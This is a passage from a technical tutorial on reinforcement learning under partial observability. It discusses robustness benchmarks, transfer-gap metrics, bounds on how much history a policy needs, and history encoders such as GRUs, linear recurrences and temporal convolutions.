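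The timing of a change also matters. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests robot-arm policies that follow written instructions using camera images. It has 22 kinds of change that are in place before the episode starts and 20 that happen while the robot is moving. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7 per cent of episodes when the place where it had to put an object was changed before the episode started, but in only 29.2 per cent when that place moved during the episode. With camera changes, it succeeded in only 6.3 per cent of episodes when the change was there from the start and 60.8 per cent when it happened during the episode, so neither type of test can replace the other. A change during the episode also makes a history encoder's earlier observations out of date.

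### Keeping some settings back

A designer who chooses the context length from results on a 40 kg mass has, in effect, trained on that mass. To avoid this, the designer can use separate settings for training, design choices and the final test. For example, they could train at 20 kg, choose the encoder's size and context length at 25 and 30 kg, and test only once at 40 kg. This separation was not always standard practice in reinforcement learning. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) agreed with earlier work that failing to separate training and test environments had held back the use of regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting).

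*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test design that is still useful. It uses three versions of each of six simulated control tasks, which range from balancing a pole on a cart to making a one-legged robot hop. In the "deterministic" version, the system parameters keep their default values. In the "random" version, each episode draws every parameter from an interval around its default. In the "extreme" version, each episode draws them from two intervals, one on either side of the random version's range. Training on the random version and testing on new draws from it measures interpolation. Testing on the extreme version measures extrapolation, which proved harder.

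The study included recurrent agents trained to adapt with a method called RL². The network receives the state, the last action, the last reward and an end-of-episode signal. It stays in the same environment for several episodes, so its memory can build up an estimate of the environment's parameters. These agents were hard to train and, with the same training resources, never performed as well as the other methods. Plain versions of two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, generalised better and interpolated fairly well after training on varied parameters.

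We cannot conclude from this that memory harms generalisation, because an agent that has not learned its training task well will also do badly in other environments, whatever its encoder could represent. The comparison also did not include a policy that received the true parameters, so it does not show how much an agent could have gained by inferring them.

A shift can also be new to one method and familiar to another. In RobustRLlib, one algorithm uses domain randomization and trains on the walking and hopping robots with gravity, body dimensions and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times their normal values. The first level of the test uses exactly 0.9 and 1.1, so it tests interpolation for this algorithm but extrapolation for a policy trained only at normal values. LIBERO-Pro2.0 provides 32 tasks for training and reserves 8 others for testing, but the same kinds of change appear in both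 groups, so a policy trained on its data would face new tasks with familiar kinds of change.

### The train-by-test table

Let $J_{i \to j}$ be the average return of a design that trains in environment $i$ and acts, without further learning, in environment $j$. Each design gets a table of these values, with a row for each training environment and a column for each test environment. With $S$ for the original environment and $T$ for the new one, four numbers summarise it:

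$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{test return} &= J_{S\to T}, \\
\text{performance drop} &= J_{S\to S} - J_{S\to T}, \\
\text{transfer gap} &= J_{T\to T} - J_{S\to T}, \\
\text{worst-case return} &= \min_{j} J_{S\to j}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The minimum in the last line covers only the test environments, so performance may be worse in an untested one. With few episodes per environment, the minimum tends to be too low, because the lowest of many noisy averages is often low partly by chance.

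Here is a made-up example with two encoders, A and B. The returns are negative because they count errors, so closer to zero is better.

| Encoder | Trained and tested in $S$ | Trained in $S$, tested in $T$ | Trained and tested in $T$ | Performance drop | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | −20 | −12 | 10 | 8 |
| B | −12 | −17 | −16 | 5 | 1 |

If the policy must be used in the new environment without retraining, B is better by 3 points. If there is time to retrain it there, A is better by 4. B is therefore more robust to this particular shift, while A is more flexible, since it does better wherever it has been trained.

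Of A's 10-point drop, 2 points remain after retraining because the new environment is slightly harder for A. The other 8 are the transfer gap, the loss from having trained in a different environment. B's 5-point drop consists of 4 points that remain after retraining and a transfer gap of 1. Those 4 points remain either because the new environment is harder for any policy or because B cannot represent what it requires. A's score of −12 in the new environment shows that a better policy exists, so at least part of B's loss comes from B itself.

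A small transfer gap is thus weak evidence of a good encoder. A policy that never pushes the mass has a gap of zero, because retraining does not change the policy. A small performance drop is also weak evidence. Among the 17 policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0 had the smallest drop under changes made before the episode, 25.1 percentage points. But it started from a success rate of only 63.8 per cent, and its average under those changes, 38.6 per cent, was the second lowest. MolmoAct2 dropped by 26.0 points and still had the highest average, 71.2 per cent.

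If the policy will spend only part of its time in the new environment, the choice between A and B depends on the size of that part. When a fraction $p$ of episodes comes from $T$, A's expected return is $-10 - 10p$ and B's is $-12 - 5p$, so A is better as long as $p$ is below 0.4. If each policy is judged only by its return in the worse of the two environments, B is better, with −17 against A's −20.

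Computing the transfer gap requires retraining, which is often impossible on a real machine. LIBERO-Pro2.0 obtained a rough substitute by training the model π0.5 further on eight tasks with five kinds of change, using ten demonstrations per task, and then testing it on other tasks with the same kinds of change. Average success rose from 47.9 to 70.1 per cent. With an obstacle in the robot's path, it rose from 19.8 to 96.3 per cent, so the original policy had lacked suitable training, not the ability to avoid obstacles. With a miscalibrated camera, it rose only from 8.1 to 20.8 per cent. The implied gap is much smaller there only because the policy did badly both before and after the extra training.

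To examine what an encoder has learned, which these numbers don't measure, one can train a small model, called a probe, to predict a quantity such as the mass from $z_t$. Even if the probe predicts it well, the policy may not use that information.

### Scores scaled between the best and worst method

Returns from different tasks have different units, so benchmark tables often convert them to a scale from 0 to 100. One common method sets the worst policy in each column to 0 and the best to 100:

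$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{J - J_{\text{worst}}}{J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{worst}}}.$$

In the example, this scaling gives A 100 and B 0 in the original environment, then A 0 and B 100 in the transfer test. B appears to have improved by 100 points, although its return fell by 5. The scaling also turns differences of 2 and 3 points into the same difference of 100.

The scores also depend on which other methods are in the comparison. If we add a third encoder that fails completely in the transfer test, with a return of −60, A's score there rises from 0 to 93 even though A hasn't changed. A point can also represent different amounts of return in different tasks, so readers can't recover a performance drop from an average of these scores over many tasks.

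Fixed reference returns avoid most of this. Chen and colleagues use the same formula, but with two reference values per task that are fixed across methods and shifts. For the hopping robot, these are a random policy's return of −20.27 and an expert's return of 3234.3. A score of 60 therefore represents the same return before and after the shift. The choice of references still affects how much each task counts in an average, so any test report should also include the raw returns.

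### Seeds and matched baselines

Training the same design twice can give quite different policies. Suppose each encoder's return in the transfer test has a standard deviation of 4 across training runs. With five runs of each, the standard error of the difference between A and B is $4\sqrt{2/5}$, about 2.5, so B's lead of 3 could easily be chance. With 30 runs of each, the standard error is about 1.0. Running more test episodes with the same policies would not reduce this error, because the variation comes from training.

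RobustRLlib uses five training runs, tests each for 20 episodes, and calculates confidence intervals by resampling the runs. The choice of baseline also matters. Three of its offline methods, which learn from recorded data, add generated future trajectories to a standard algorithm called IQL. They scored 9.8 points above the average of the library's six standard algorithms, but only 2.5 above IQL itself, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.3 to 4.9. Most of their apparent advantage therefore came from IQL, which was already a strong algorithm. A fair comparison of encoders similarly keeps the learning algorithm fixed and changes only the encoder.

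### What the 2026 benchmarks found

RobustRLlib has 273 test settings. Its main comparison runs 20 algorithms on 220 of them, including walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Each algorithm normally follows its own training procedure, and the policy then stays fixed. From the mildest level of shift to the most severe, scores fell for both standard algorithms and those designed for robustness, and the robust algorithms' lead shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1.

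The kind of shift a method was built for did not reliably predict where it did best. Among methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, domain randomization did best under changed dynamics, as intended, but also under delays. ATLA-SA, which trains against an opponent that corrupts the policy's observations, did best under both observation and action shifts. The comparison cannot show how much ATLA-SA's recurrent policy, which has a 100-step history, contributed to this result, because the method also penalizes unstable actions and trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO.

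RobustRLlib can search for the small change in an observation that most alters the policy's action, but the search only works on feed-forward policies, which have no memory, so it can't be used to test recurrent ones. A search that considers only the current action could also miss the delayed effects that Wang and colleagues found in policies with memory.

The robot-arm policies in LIBERO-Pro2.0 had success rates between 63.8 and 98.5 per cent under normal conditions. Changes made before the episode lowered these rates by about 32 percentage points on average, and changes during the episode lowered them by 26.5. The ranking of the policies also changed. FastWAM succeeded more often than π0.5 under normal conditions (97.8 per cent against 93.3), but less often when changes occurred during the episode (70.1 per cent against 73.8).

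In both benchmarks, policies also did much worse under several shifts at once. In one example, π0.5 succeeded 70.0 per cent of the time under one change and 92.5 per cent under another. If the two changes caused failures independently, it would have succeeded about 65 per cent of the time under both, but it succeeded only 12.5 per cent of the time. Four other policies did about as badly. In RobustRLlib, two of the strongest methods fell below half their normal score under combined shifts. A designer who expects a heavier load and a slower control loop at the same time therefore needs to test them together.

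### How much sensor error a policy can tolerate

All these tests fix a shift and measure the loss. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, fix the acceptable loss and compute the largest shift that stays within it. They start from a POMDP with known observation probabilities $O$ and a policy with a finite number of memory states. If $V_O$ is the policy's expected return under $O$ and $\Delta$ the acceptable loss, they look for

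$$\delta^* = \max\{\delta : V_O - V_{O'} \le \Delta \ \text{ for every } O' \text{ within } \delta \text{ of } O\}.$$

"Within $\delta$" means that no observation probability changes by more than $\delta$, and observations that were impossible stay impossible. A larger $\delta$ allows more sensor models, so the worst-case return never rises as $\delta$ grows. The algorithm can therefore find the limit by repeatedly halving an interval, computing the worst case at each step.

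In one version, the sensor's errors depend only on the state and the action. In the other, they can also depend on the history, so they can be timed to do the most damage. The second version is more pessimistic but much easier to compute, because the errors need to depend only on the policy's current memory state rather than the full history. For a rover that has to judge whether it can cross a patch of sand, the tolerable error at a 10 per cent loss was 0.108 in the first version and 0.101 in the second.

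Tolerance varied far more between tasks. In Tiger, where an agent listens at two doors and must avoid the one with a tiger behind it, a change of 0.003 in the observation probabilities can reduce the return by 5 per cent. In RockSample, where a rover tests rocks with an unreliable sensor, the same loss requires a change of 0.141, and even the worst possible sensor reduces the return by no more than 35 per cent. These percentages need careful interpretation because adding a constant to every reward changes them without changing the policy's behaviour.

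The method requires a full model of the task and does not apply directly to a neural encoder, whose memory takes continuous values. Where it applies, it gives a guarantee that no finite set of test runs can provide.

One of its examples also shows a benefit of memory. Two policies inspect machine parts, and both let through about one faulty part in 100. One relies on a sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time, while the other uses a sensor that is right only 90 per cent of the time and must combine measurements to do as well. Kraske and colleagues found that the second policy tolerated considerably more measurement error, except when the acceptable loss was so large that almost any sensor would do.

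## Deciding how much history to give the policy

The simplest history encoder keeps only the last few observations and actions, so the designer only has to choose the context length. A longer history contains more information about the hidden state, but it splits the data into more distinct cases, with fewer samples of each. François-Lavet and colleagues derived an upper bound for each side of this trade-off, the asymptotic bias that remains even with unlimited data and the overfitting caused by limited data.

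The analysis does not use neural networks. The encoder $\phi$ is fixed and can output only finitely many summaries, $|\phi(\mathcal{H})|$ in total. For each summary and action, the learner counts how often each summary came next and averages the rewards. It then computes the policy that would be optimal if those estimates were exact. Any loss therefore comes from information that $\phi$ discards or from too few samples, not from training that failed to converge.

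### What a short history can cost

Suppose that $\phi$ is approximately sufficient: the belief given the summary is never more than a total of $\epsilon$ away from the belief given the whole history. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the bias satisfies

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi_\infty} \le \frac{2\epsilon R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

To see why, consider two histories with the same summary. Each history's belief is within $\epsilon$ of the summary's belief, so the two beliefs are within $2\epsilon$ of each other. The value of an action is an average over hidden states, weighted by the belief, and in any one state it lies between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the return from earning the top reward forever. A total change of $2\epsilon$ in the weights moves at most $\epsilon$ of probability from the worst state to the best, so an action's value can differ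 between the two histories by at most $\epsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The policy has to treat the histories alike, and by an earlier result on merging states, the resulting loss is at most $2/(1-\gamma)^2$ times this difference, which gives the bound.

Because of the cube, the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is very small. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the bound equals $16{,}000\,\epsilon R_{\max}$, while no policy can collect more than $20R_{\max}$, so $\epsilon$ must be below 0.00125. For two hidden states, that is roughly the difference between a probability of 50 per cent and one of 50.06 per cent.

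### What a long history can cost

The second bound is

$$V^{\pi_\infty} - V^{\pi_D} \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|\phi(\mathcal{H})|\,|A|^{1+|\phi(\mathcal{H})|}}{\delta}},$$

where $n$ is the number of independent samples of each pair of summary and action, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails.

For a single policy and a single pair, the estimated value is an average of $n$ samples, each between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Hoeffding's inequality shows that a large error in such an average becomes exponentially unlikely as $n$ grows. But the learner picks the policy that looks best in the data, and a policy may look best because its errors happen to be favourable. The estimates therefore have to be accurate for every policy at once. There are $|A|^{|\phi(\mathcal{H})|}$ deterministic policies and $|\phi(\mathcal{H})|\,|A|$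 pairs, and dividing $\delta$ among the combinations produces the logarithm. One-step errors also add up over the rest of the episode, which contributes another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The leading factor of 2 appears because the learner can overrate the policy it picks and underrate the better one.

In a task with 5 observations, 2 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a history of one observation has 5 possible values, and each further step multiplies that number by 10. No policy can lose more than $20R_{\max}$, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below that value, which happens when $n$ exceeds 800 times the logarithm.

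| Observations kept | Summaries | Deterministic policies | Samples needed per pair | Samples needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 32 | about 7,600 | 76,000 |
| 2 | 50 | about $10^{15}$ | about 34,000 | 3.4 million |
| 3 | 500 | about $3 \times 10^{150}$ | about 286,000 | 286 million |

For long histories, each additional step multiplies the total samples needed by almost 100, because there are ten times as many pairs and each pair needs nearly ten times as many samples.

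These figures are unsuitable for planning data collection because they allow for every possible policy, including absurd ones, and require $n$ samples even of histories that the system hardly ever produces. François-Lavet and colleagues call both bounds loose and recommend choosing the representation on held-out data. They add that such bounds are not very informative about neural networks, which often generalise well despite having enormous numbers of parameters. The bounds are still useful for showing that an extra observation is worth including only if it improves the belief enough to make up for the larger number of summaries.

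### Fifty random POMDPs and a microgrid

François-Lavet and colleagues checked the direction on 50 randomly generated POMDPs with five hidden states, two actions and five observations, the same sizes as in the table. Half the time, the sensor gave the observation that matched the state. Each dataset held between 2 and 5,000 trajectories of 100 random actions, and they estimated each learned policy's return from 1,000 new episodes in the same POMDP.

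The shortest history gave the highest return when there were only a few trajectories, and the best length increased with the number of trajectories. The largest datasets contain about 500 samples per pair for histories of three observations. At that size, the overfitting bound is still 24 times the largest possible return, even though longer histories had already become the better choice.

The experiment also shows how much luck matters with little data. In one POMDP, the researchers built 50 policies, each from a dataset of five trajectories, using histories of two observations. The true return was 28 for the worst policy, 33 for the median and 42 for the best. Replacing the table of counts with a neural network reduced the damage from small datasets, but policies with longer histories still overfitted more.

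The second test used a small electricity network for one household, with solar panels, a battery and a hydrogen store. Each hour, the policy decides whether to turn electricity into hydrogen, turn hydrogen back into electricity, or leave the store alone. It observes the battery level and the recent history of consumption and solar production, which gives clues to the time of day, the weather and the season. Failing to meet demand costs €2 per kilowatt-hour. The solar data came from a real home in Belgium, while the consumption profile was synthetic.

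The researchers trained the network on one year of data, scored it on a second year after each pass, and kept the version with the highest score. They tested that version on a third year. To imitate smaller datasets, they cut each season into up to 16 blocks and repeated one block to fill the season. With 16 blocks, a season of about 91 days contained less than six days of distinct data. Longer histories did better than short ones only when the data had enough variety. The network had convolutional layers designed for time series, so a suitable architecture did not remove this trade-off.

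### Planning less far ahead

Like shortening the history, training with a discount factor $\Gamma$ below the true $\gamma$ can reduce overfitting at the expense of some bias. It gives distant rewards less weight, so estimation errors add up over fewer steps. In the example with one observation, lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.9 cuts the samples needed per pair from about 7,600 to 1,900. The lower figure is for the return computed with 0.9, so it leaves out the bias. But a reward 20 steps away then counts for 12 per cent of its value instead of 36.

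On ten random POMDPs with eight states and eight observations, a low training discount factor worked better with little data and a high one with plenty, though the effect was smaller than that of history length. In the microgrid study, the discount factor rose during training from 0.9 to at most 0.98, so using the validation year to choose when to stop training also meant choosing a discount factor. Even at 0.98 per hour, a reward a week away keeps only 3 per cent of its value. This horizon is short for a system that stores summer energy for the winter, but the policy earns its reward for hydrogen as soon as the hydrogen is made.

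### When old observations stop mattering

A short window does little harm if older observations hardly affect the belief. Imagine two observers who start with different beliefs about a system and then see the same actions and observations. If Bayes' rule brings their beliefs together, the filter, meaning the rule that updates the belief, is stable. Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025), in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, assume that every update shrinks the distance between two beliefs by at least a fixed fraction $\rho$. After $l$ shared steps, the distance is then at most

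$$(1-\rho)^l,$$

measured as half the sum of absolute differences. To bring it below 0.01 takes 7 steps if $\rho = 0.5$, 44 steps if $\rho = 0.1$ and 459 steps if $\rho = 0.01$.

This makes a window of $l$ steps approximately sufficient with $\epsilon = 2(1-\rho)^l$, which can be used in the bias bound. For $\rho = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the bias bound of François-Lavet and colleagues drops below the largest possible return at 71 steps. A tighter bound by Anjarlekar and colleagues drops below the largest possible return at 30 steps, but it bounds the error in predicted value rather than the lost return.

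Whether a filter is stable depends on the dynamics and the sensor. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, gave the first explicit rate at which the loss shrinks with window length, along with a condition that a designer can check. It uses the Dobrushin coefficient, which measures how much the rows of a probability table overlap. For two rows, take the smaller probability in each column and add these up; the coefficient is the lowest total over all pairs of rows. In their example the rows are $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac34,0,\tfrac14)$. The last two overlap least, and the coefficient is $\tfrac14$. The filter is stable if

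$$(1-\delta(T))\,(2-\delta(O)) < 1,$$

where $\delta(T)$ is the lowest coefficient of the transition tables over all actions and $\delta(O)$ is the coefficient of the observation table. With $\delta(T) = \tfrac14$, the second coefficient must exceed $\tfrac23$, so different states have to produce rather similar observations. It seems odd that a better sensor should make the condition harder to meet. The reason is that the condition relies on the dynamics to bring beliefs together, and treats the sensor only as something that might drive them apart.

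In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) assume nothing about the dynamics and rely on the sensor instead. They require that any two beliefs a distance $d$ apart give observation probabilities at least $\kappa d$ apart. After $t$ steps, the expected distance between the correct belief and one that started from a uniform guess is then at most $(1-\kappa^4)^t S$, where $S$ is the number of states. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has $\kappa = \tfrac12$. For this sensor and five states, the bound falls below 0.01 after 97 steps.

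Neither condition covers a spring controller that has to work with several masses. A 20 kg mass never turns into a 40 kg mass during an episode, so the transition rows for the two do not overlap. A single position reading can't distinguish them either. A window of several readings and forces can, but not always. Without the spring, if a mass has been coasting for longer than the window, the readings can't be used to tell how heavy it is.

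### The trade-off with a window, in 2026

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, combine filter stability with the cost of learning from limited data. Their learner takes random actions in one long run, estimates how windows of $m$ observations follow one another, and computes the best policy for those estimates. With rewards between −1 and 1, its loss is at most

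$$\frac{3\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4(1-\rho)^{m-1}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the permitted error in the estimated probabilities. More data reduce the first term and a longer window reduces the second. However, the run needed for a given $\eta$ grows roughly as $(|A|/\beta)^{2m}$, where $\beta$ is the probability of the least likely observation in any state.

Their own test task, Probe, shows how far such guarantees are from practice. Its hidden state takes one of two values and switches with probability 0.05 per step. The agent can give up a step's reward for a nearly reliable look at the state, or bet on one of the values. For this task $\beta = 0.025$ and $\rho = 0.0025$, so each extra step of history multiplies the required data by 14,400. With a discount of 0.95, returns can reach 20, and their rule for choosing $m$ gives a window of over 3,300 steps to guarantee a loss of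 at most 1.

In simulations with windows of one to five observations, the best achievable return rose with each added observation, and with enough data the learned policies came close to it. A longer window helps because the agent can bet on the result of one look until that look is about to leave the window, then look again. Even a window of a few steps is useful because a look stays informative for a while, which a worst-case value of $\rho$ does not capture.

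Many tasks also impose limits on the policy, such as a cap on energy use. A short window can then introduce error into the estimate of which policies stay within the limit. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that this error, like the error in reward, shrinks geometrically with window length when the filter is stable.

In some systems, the last $m$ steps determine the hidden state exactly. For example, two noiseless position readings determine velocity when the constants and the force are known. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that the amount of data needed for such systems grows exponentially with $m$ but not with episode length.

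### Remembering without a long window

A window has to reach back to the oldest observation that matters and so includes everything since. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, study a cheaper summary, a running average

$$z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,o_t,$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and each observation coded as a vector. Their main example is a corridor of length $k$ with a sign at the start that shows which way to turn at the end. A window must span the whole corridor, and the complexity of the functions to learn grows exponentially with $k$. With $\lambda = (k-1)/k$ it grows only polynomially. In a corridor of eight squares, the sign still has a weight of 4 to 5 per cent in the average at the end, enough for a policy to read. When they trained agents with the algorithm PPO, the running average also did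 better than the window in long corridors. If $\lambda$ is below one half, the average forgets so quickly that it has no advantage over a window in their analysis.

Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, do not rely on forgetting at all. They require only that some rule can guess the hidden state from a single observation and be right with at least a fixed probability, whatever the state. If that probability is one half, at least one of the last seven guesses is right more than 99 per cent of the time. A correct guess, together with the later actions and observations, determines the belief. Because nobody knows which guesses are correct, the summary holds the last seven steps and, for each guess, the probability that it was the most recent correct one.

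This covers a case that the stability conditions exclude. Suppose the sensor shows everything except a mass with two possible values. A coin toss gives the right mass half the time, so the requirement holds. Once the controller has identified the mass, the seven probabilities favour the guesses that agree with it, so the summary retains the mass long after the push that revealed it has left the window. Dobson and colleagues also constructed a POMDP in which a compact summary of this kind is enough, even though the filter needs a number of steps proportional to the number of states to forget its starting point. Their algorithm requires the full model, so the result shows that a small memory can be enough but doesn't show that a recurrent network will learn it.

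### The smallest memory a task requires

How far back a policy must look and how much it must remember are separate questions. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how many bits a policy must remember to reproduce a given expert. In one task, a robot sees which of two sides to grasp an object from and which of two slots to put it in, and then has to wait. Its action while waiting depends on neither cue, but it must remember both, which takes 2 bits. After the grasp it needs 1 bit, and after placing the object it needs none. The robot would not need to remember the slot if it were shown again before placement.

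In another task, the object had one of up to 512 masses. The mass changed how the arm moved but never which action the expert chose, so the policy needed no memory during the grasp, although identifying one of 512 masses takes 9 bits. Policies trained with a small penalty on memory use stored at most 0.10 bits in this phase and completed 91 to 99 per cent of episodes. An encoder that also had to identify the mass stored up to 8.71 bits.

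The amount of memory a policy needs does not grow with the length of the delay, but learning to use that memory becomes harder. On a standard memory test with a delay of 100 steps, all 32 training runs that had to retain two or three bits failed. A recurrent policy's failure on a long task therefore does not show that its memory vector is too small.

The zero-bit result holds for one expert and one range of masses. If a heavier object required a different grip, the robot would have to remember the mass.

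### The bounds assume an unchanged environment

All these guarantees compare policies in the environment that produced the data or that the model describes. Even the microgrid's test year, which had new weather, used the same house, panels and battery. With unlimited data from the free 20 kg mass, both bounds correctly give zero loss for an encoder that relies on the force sum, but neither bound applies at 40 kg, where that encoder fails.

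Filter stability does give a limited result about wrong models. Suppose a controller updates its belief with slightly wrong dynamics, and each update adds an error of at most $e$. If every update also shrinks earlier errors by the fraction $\rho$, the total can never exceed

$$e + (1-\rho)e + (1-\rho)^2e + \dots = \frac{e}{\rho}.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the belief is off by at most 0.1. But this bound applies to a controller that computes beliefs explicitly, and a learned encoder may not behave like one. When a mass stays constant through the episode, $\rho$ is zero and small errors can build up without this limit.

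The bounds also can't be used to determine whether a changed environment calls for a longer or shorter history. More steps may let the policy identify the new mass, or they may give it another spurious history feature to rely on. Researchers have therefore measured the effect directly on simulated walking robots and on robot arms. A year of validation data from one house is a sound basis for choosing the context length for another year in that house, but not for a house with different equipment.

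## Choosing a general-purpose encoder

After choosing how many past steps to use, a designer needs an encoder to turn them into $z$. The usual general-purpose encoders are a stacked window, a gated recurrent unit, a linear recurrence, a convolution over time, and attention. Each can estimate velocity by differencing positions, and most can also learn the force sum that fails at 40 kg, so the choice of encoder does not determine which estimate the policy will use. The encoders differ in what they compute easily, how much computation they need, and how they behave on histories longer than those in training.

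In one test sequence, the free 20 kg mass coasts at 0.5 m/s, and the sensor reads 0, 5, 10 and 15 cm at 0.1-second intervals. After the same push, a 40 kg mass would produce readings of 0, 2.5, 5 and 7.5 cm.

### Stacked windows

A stacked window joins the last $k$ observations, and usually the actions between them, into one long vector without summarising them, so the policy network has to extract the useful information itself. The network needs only two weights of opposite sign to subtract one reading from another, such as 10 cm from 15 cm. But it has separate weights for each position in the window, so it has to learn what a signal from three steps ago means independently of what the same signal from four steps ago means.

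With a window encoder, the policy receives only the last $k$ steps, however long the episode is. Older steps are dropped, including the push that set the mass moving. A policy with a short window therefore can't rely on the total force since the start, but it also can't retain a mass it identified earlier.

A less obvious problem with leaving out the actions is that what the encoder infers then depends on the policy. *A Convolution and Attention Based Encoder for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Wang and Chen, 2025) treats a window of observations as the state of a new, fully observable problem. In its derivation, the probabilities of the next observation depend on the policy. The window does not show which actions the controller took, so inferring the hidden state means assuming its usual actions. If the policy changes, the same observations can imply a different hidden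 state, which is a form of history shift.

### Gated recurrent units

A GRU keeps a memory vector and revises it at each step. With $e_t$ for the input (the new observation and the last action), the update is

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_t &= \sigma(W_u e_t + U_u z_{t-1} + b_u), \\
g_t &= \sigma(W_g e_t + U_g z_{t-1} + b_g), \\
\tilde z_t &= \tanh\bigl(W e_t + U(g_t \odot z_{t-1}) + b\bigr), \\
z_t &= (1-u_t)\odot z_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde z_t .
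\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The reset gate $g_t$ sets how much of the old memory enters the proposed new value $\tilde z_t$. The update gate $u_t$ sets how far the memory moves towards that value. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the offsets $b$.

In a simple example, the memory is one number that starts at zero. The weights of the update gate are zero, so $u_t = \sigma(0) = 0.5$, and the proposal is the current reading, which the tanh changes by less than 1 per cent for readings this small, in metres. Each step then moves the memory halfway to the new reading.

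| Reading (cm) | Memory after the update (cm) | Reading minus memory (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| 15 | 10.6 | 4.4 |

The memory lags behind the mass, and the gap settles at 5 cm, the distance the mass travels per step. With the 40 kg mass, the gap settles at 2.5 cm, so this estimate transfers. For this estimate, the policy has to subtract the memory from the current reading, which may be one reason Char and Schneider found it so useful to pass $o_t$ to the policy directly.

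The same unit can learn to sum the forces. It adds a small multiple of each force to its memory while the controller pushes, then closes the update gate ($u_t$ near zero) while the mass coasts. A GRU can hold a value for a long time this way, but keeping half of it for 1,000 steps requires an average $u_t$ below 0.0007.

A recurrent encoder can hold a value more easily than it can learn to do so. Training sends an error signal backwards through the updates, usually for a limited number of steps. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, only 0.003 per cent remains after 100 steps. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem and a second one, saturation. Large weights push the memory units to the ends of their range, where they respond little to new inputs, which makes a change in the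 dynamics harder to track.

They also compare ways of feeding the last action into the update. The usual update adds a term for the action. A multiplicative update gives each action its own weight matrix, so the same observation can change the memory differently depending on the last action. In an Atari-sized network with 18 actions, the multiplicative update raises the number of weights from 2 million to 38 million.

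### Linear recurrence and state-space models

A linear recurrent encoder drops the squeezing function between steps:

$$z_t = A_t z_{t-1} + B_t e_t .$$

The running average that Eberhard and colleagues studied is the simplest case, with $A_t = \lambda$. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba belong to the same family. The matrix $A$ is fixed in S4 but depends on the input in Mamba, so the input can affect what Mamba forgets. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) describes another member, the linear recurrent unit, whose memory holds complex numbers. Multiplying a complex number by the same factor at every step can rotate it, which suits oscillating signals such as the position of a mass on a spring.

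Because each step is linear, two consecutive steps combine into one step of the same form. A computer can therefore merge steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and process 1,024 steps in about ten rounds.

Such an encoder can easily compute differences and the force sum, which is itself a linear recurrence with $A = 1$ and $B = \Delta/20$. Estimating the mass requires dividing force by change in velocity. A linear recurrence with fixed matrices cannot do that division, so the network that reads $z$ must do it.

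With $A = 1$, the memory retains past inputs without decay, so their errors persist too. If the recorded force is always 0.1 N too high, the velocity estimate is off by 0.05 m/s after 10 seconds and by 0.5 m/s after 100. A GRU's memory cannot grow this way because its values stay between −1 and 1, but it can still reach combinations of values that did not occur in training.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found a related problem, drifting memory values, in language models, and more training made it worse. One Mamba-2 model failed on long sequences only after training on at least 7.5 times the text that a standard rule recommends for its size. Larger models also needed longer training sequences to avoid the problem. A policy that looks fully trained on short episodes may therefore be more likely to fail on long ones than an earlier version of itself, although nobody has shown this for control.

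### Convolution over time

A temporal convolution slides a short list of weights along the history:

$$c_t = \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} w_j\, o_{t-j}.$$

With $K = 2$ and weights $1/\Delta$ and $-1/\Delta$, the output is the differencing estimate at every step. Unlike a stacked window, this encoder uses the same weights at all times, so it has to learn differencing only once. On the test sequence, it outputs 0.5 m/s three times. Averaging these outputs cancels the intermediate readings and leaves the total distance divided by the total time. This reduces the effect of sensor noise but adds some lag.

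To cover more history, designers stack convolutional layers and double the spacing between inputs from one layer to the next. Six layers with $K = 2$ then cover 64 steps. As with a window, earlier steps have no effect on the output, so longer episodes do not disrupt the encoder.

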